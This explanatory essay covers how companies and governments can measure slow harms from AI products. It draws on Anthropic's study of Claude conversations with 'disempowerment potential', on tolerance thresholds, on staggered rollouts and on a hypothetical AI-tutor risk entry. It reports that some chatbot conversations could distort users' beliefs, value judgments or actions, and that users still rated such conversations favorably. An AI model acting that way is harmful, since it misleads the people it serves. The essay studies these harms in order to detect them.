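
A company can look for harm in its own records without waiting for complaints. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values.

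A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as requests for technical help. A larger one rated the rest from none to severe, and software then grouped similar conversations and summarized them so that researchers did not have to read users' messages. Anthropic published these rates for the severe level:

| What the conversation could distort | Frequency |
|---|---|
| The user's beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 |
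| The user's value judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| The user's actions | 1 in 6,000 |

Sharma and colleagues calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in the first category. Rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

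User ratings alone would have hidden problems that were visible in the logs. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favorably.

The rates are uncertain. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so this is a loose standard. Because these conversations are so rare, false positives could also make up much of the count, as in OpenAI's figures on distress.

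Potential for harm also doesn't establish that harm occurred. Someone who sends a breakup message written by Claude might otherwise have sent a worse one written by a friend. Sharma and colleagues had no comparison group and saw only what users typed. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that people had acted on false beliefs. The true rate could be higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

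Privacy limits the method most when harms develop slowly. The researchers could analyze only single conversations, whereas dependence on a chatbot may develop over hundreds. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied trends using conversations that users had submitted with feedback. Disempowerment potential rose in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the users who gave feedback may have changed, so the rise doesn't show that Claude became more harmful. Linking each person's conversations over several years would give better evidence, but it would create a detailed record of the lives of people in distress.

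The choice of categories also affects which harms researchers find. Sharma and colleagues did not count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless people need that skill to understand the world or act on their values. In their example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. This definition is reasonable for their purpose, but a tutor that weakened pupils' algebra might not appear in their figures.

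### Setting a tolerance

Standing conditions would set off an ordinary alarm constantly, so Gomez and colleagues suggested borrowing the idea of a tolerance from finance. Banks expect some fraud and act when losses exceed a tolerance. British regulators require financial firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

To track diffuse harms from AI, companies and regulators would have to agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously to establish a baseline, and then set tolerances. The trigger for action could be a sudden spike, a sustained rise, or a rate above a fixed level. Currently, OpenAI publishes figures for possible psychosis or mania, while Anthropic measures disempowerment potential, so nobody can add or compare their figures. Banks had a similar problem until international rules gave them common categories for their losses.

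Suppose 0.15% of a chatbot's conversations normally show some sign of distress, and its developer checks a random million each week. It would expect 1,500 cases, with a standard deviation of about 39. If it investigated every count above 1,577, two standard deviations above the baseline, chance alone would cause about one false alarm a year. With a limit of 1,616, or three standard deviations, there would be about one every 14 years. But a developer that tracked 50 signs with the stricter limit would have three or four false alarms a year. Real counts would also vary with school exams, holidays and news, which would cause more false alarms.

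A developer could avoid many false alarms by comparing each year with the one before, but it might miss a slow rise. If it tolerated increases of up to 10% a year, a harm that grew by 9% a year would nearly double in eight years without triggering an alarm. Shifting baselines misled fisheries scientists in the same way. The developer has to keep using the original baseline, even if it also tracks recent changes.

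Gomez and colleagues proposed this method for AI but did not test it, and they found no AI framework that uses it. The financial examples are only partly encouraging, because a bank can count its fraud losses in money, while distress is harder to measure. A new version of the detection software can also suddenly change the measured rate of distress. A developer would have to run both versions on the same conversations for a while to tell whether the users or the software had changed.

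### Releasing a product in stages

A rate above its tolerance shows that something has changed, but not what caused it. To test whether a product is the cause, a company or government can introduce it in different places at different times, in random order. The places still waiting for it then show what would have happened without it. Economists were able to make a similar comparison because Facebook happened to spread from college to college, and American veterans' hospitals planned one when they tested colonoscopy software.

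A staggered rollout can reveal even harms or benefits that take decades to appear. In the 1980s, health workers in the Gambia added a hepatitis B vaccine to infants' routine vaccinations in one area after another over about four years. Researchers planned to follow the vaccinated infants and those born in areas still waiting for the vaccine, and to compare their rates of liver cancer as adults. The two groups stay different for life because the vaccine has to be given early. With software such as an AI tutor, the comparison ends once every school has it, and any harm that takes longer to appear is hard to detect.

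People in the waiting group may also use something similar. Pupils whose school has no tutor can still ask a free chatbot at home, and if they do, the comparison measures only the tutor's effect beyond the chatbot's. And if the product is good, people miss its benefits while they wait. A ministry can limit that loss by making only some schools wait, but a company whose rivals are about to release similar products has little reason to wait at all.

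### A register entry for lost practice

A ministry could use several of these methods in one entry on a risk list. The example below, with invented dates and numbers, covers an AI tutor that a country gives to every pupil.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Pupils practice less and become less able to solve problems alone |
| Mechanism | Asking the tutor is quicker than struggling with a problem, and better homework marks hide the loss from teachers |
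| Main indicator | Average score of 14-year-olds on a yearly mathematics test without AI |
| Early indicator | Share of problems for which pupils ask for the answer before trying, from the tutor's logs |
| Baseline | The test in May 2027, before any school has the tutor, and later scores in 290 randomly chosen schools that wait until September 2029 |
| Tolerance | A score 0.1 standard deviations below that of the waiting schools |
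| Trigger | Any statistically clear gap leads to an investigation. A gap beyond the tolerance means the tutor gives only hints from the next term |
| Owner | The national examinations office measures, and the education minister acts |
| Review | Every September from 2028, with a decision on whether to continue in September 2029 |

The main indicator is what pupils can do rather than how much they practice, because good explanations could more than make up for lost practice. The early indicator, how often pupils ask the tutor for answers, can change within weeks, but it only suggests what to investigate. A rise might mean that the tutor is making pupils lazy or that teachers have set harder work.

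The tolerance is a political choice as much as a scientific one. A fall of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average pupil only from the 50th to the 46th percentile of the earlier scores. But if 10% of pupils previously scored below a minimum standard, about 11.9% now would. In a country with 700,000 pupils in each year group, that is about 13,000 more pupils per year group. A minister who thought this too many could choose a lower tolerance, but would need to test more pupils to detect the smaller fall reliably.

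The number of schools follows from a sample-size calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.1 standard deviations, the examinations office would need about 1,570 pupils in each group if it could pick them one by one. But pupils at the same school resemble each other, so each extra pupil from a school adds less information. The office has to multiply the sample by

1 + (pupils tested per school − 1) × similarity

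The similarity is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. If it is 0.15 and the office tests 25 pupils per school, the multiplier is 4.6, so the office needs about 7,200 pupils from 290 schools in each group. Testing 100 pupils per school would reduce the number of schools only to about 250. Adjusting for the same schools' 2027 scores could reduce that number considerably.

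The earlier trigger is needed because the estimate would be imprecise. If the true loss were exactly 0.1 standard deviations, the measured gap would reach the tolerance only about half the time but would trigger an investigation about 80% of the time.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey, some of whom practiced mathematics with a version of GPT-4. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did better during practice, but on a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without AI. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did not score significantly lower. The trial covered only a few sessions with a model that is now old, so the effect of using a better tutor for several years still needs to be measured.

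### False alarms, long lists and control of the data

An entry like this can miss a real harm or find one that doesn't exist. Suppose a government writes entries for 100 suspected slow harms, and only 10 are real and large enough to reach their tolerance, while the other 90 don't exist. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real harm and a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding one, the tests will detect eight of the 10 real harms and raise about two false alarms. That would be a good result for an investigation, but if bans followed automatically, about two harmless products would be banned. Without random comparison groups, the results would be worse because the effects of other changes could be mistaken for harm from the technology.

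The larger problem is the cost of measuring 100 entries. The tutor entry requires a test of more than 14,000 pupils each year. A government that can't afford many such tests may fill the remaining entries with general statements, as platforms have often done under the Digital Services Act. It would do better to keep a short list of harms, each with a tolerance and an owner, and a longer list that officials review each year without measuring every harm. Harms that could affect many people and would be hard to reverse should go on the short list first.

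Control of the data is harder to settle. Gomez and colleagues warned that, without agreed definitions, developers would implicitly set their own baselines. A developer could start measuring after most people had adopted its product, or change what counts as asking for an answer. It also has little incentive to report a worrying trend. Outsiders can't easily replace its data, since complaints are incomplete and surveys rely on people's memories.

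In the tutor's case, the examinations office collects the main indicator itself and needs the company's data only for the early indicator. As the customer, the ministry can define that early indicator in its contract, require data from the first day and pay an auditor to check them. It has no contract with the makers of the free chatbots that pupils use at home, so only a law could require those makers to provide the same data.
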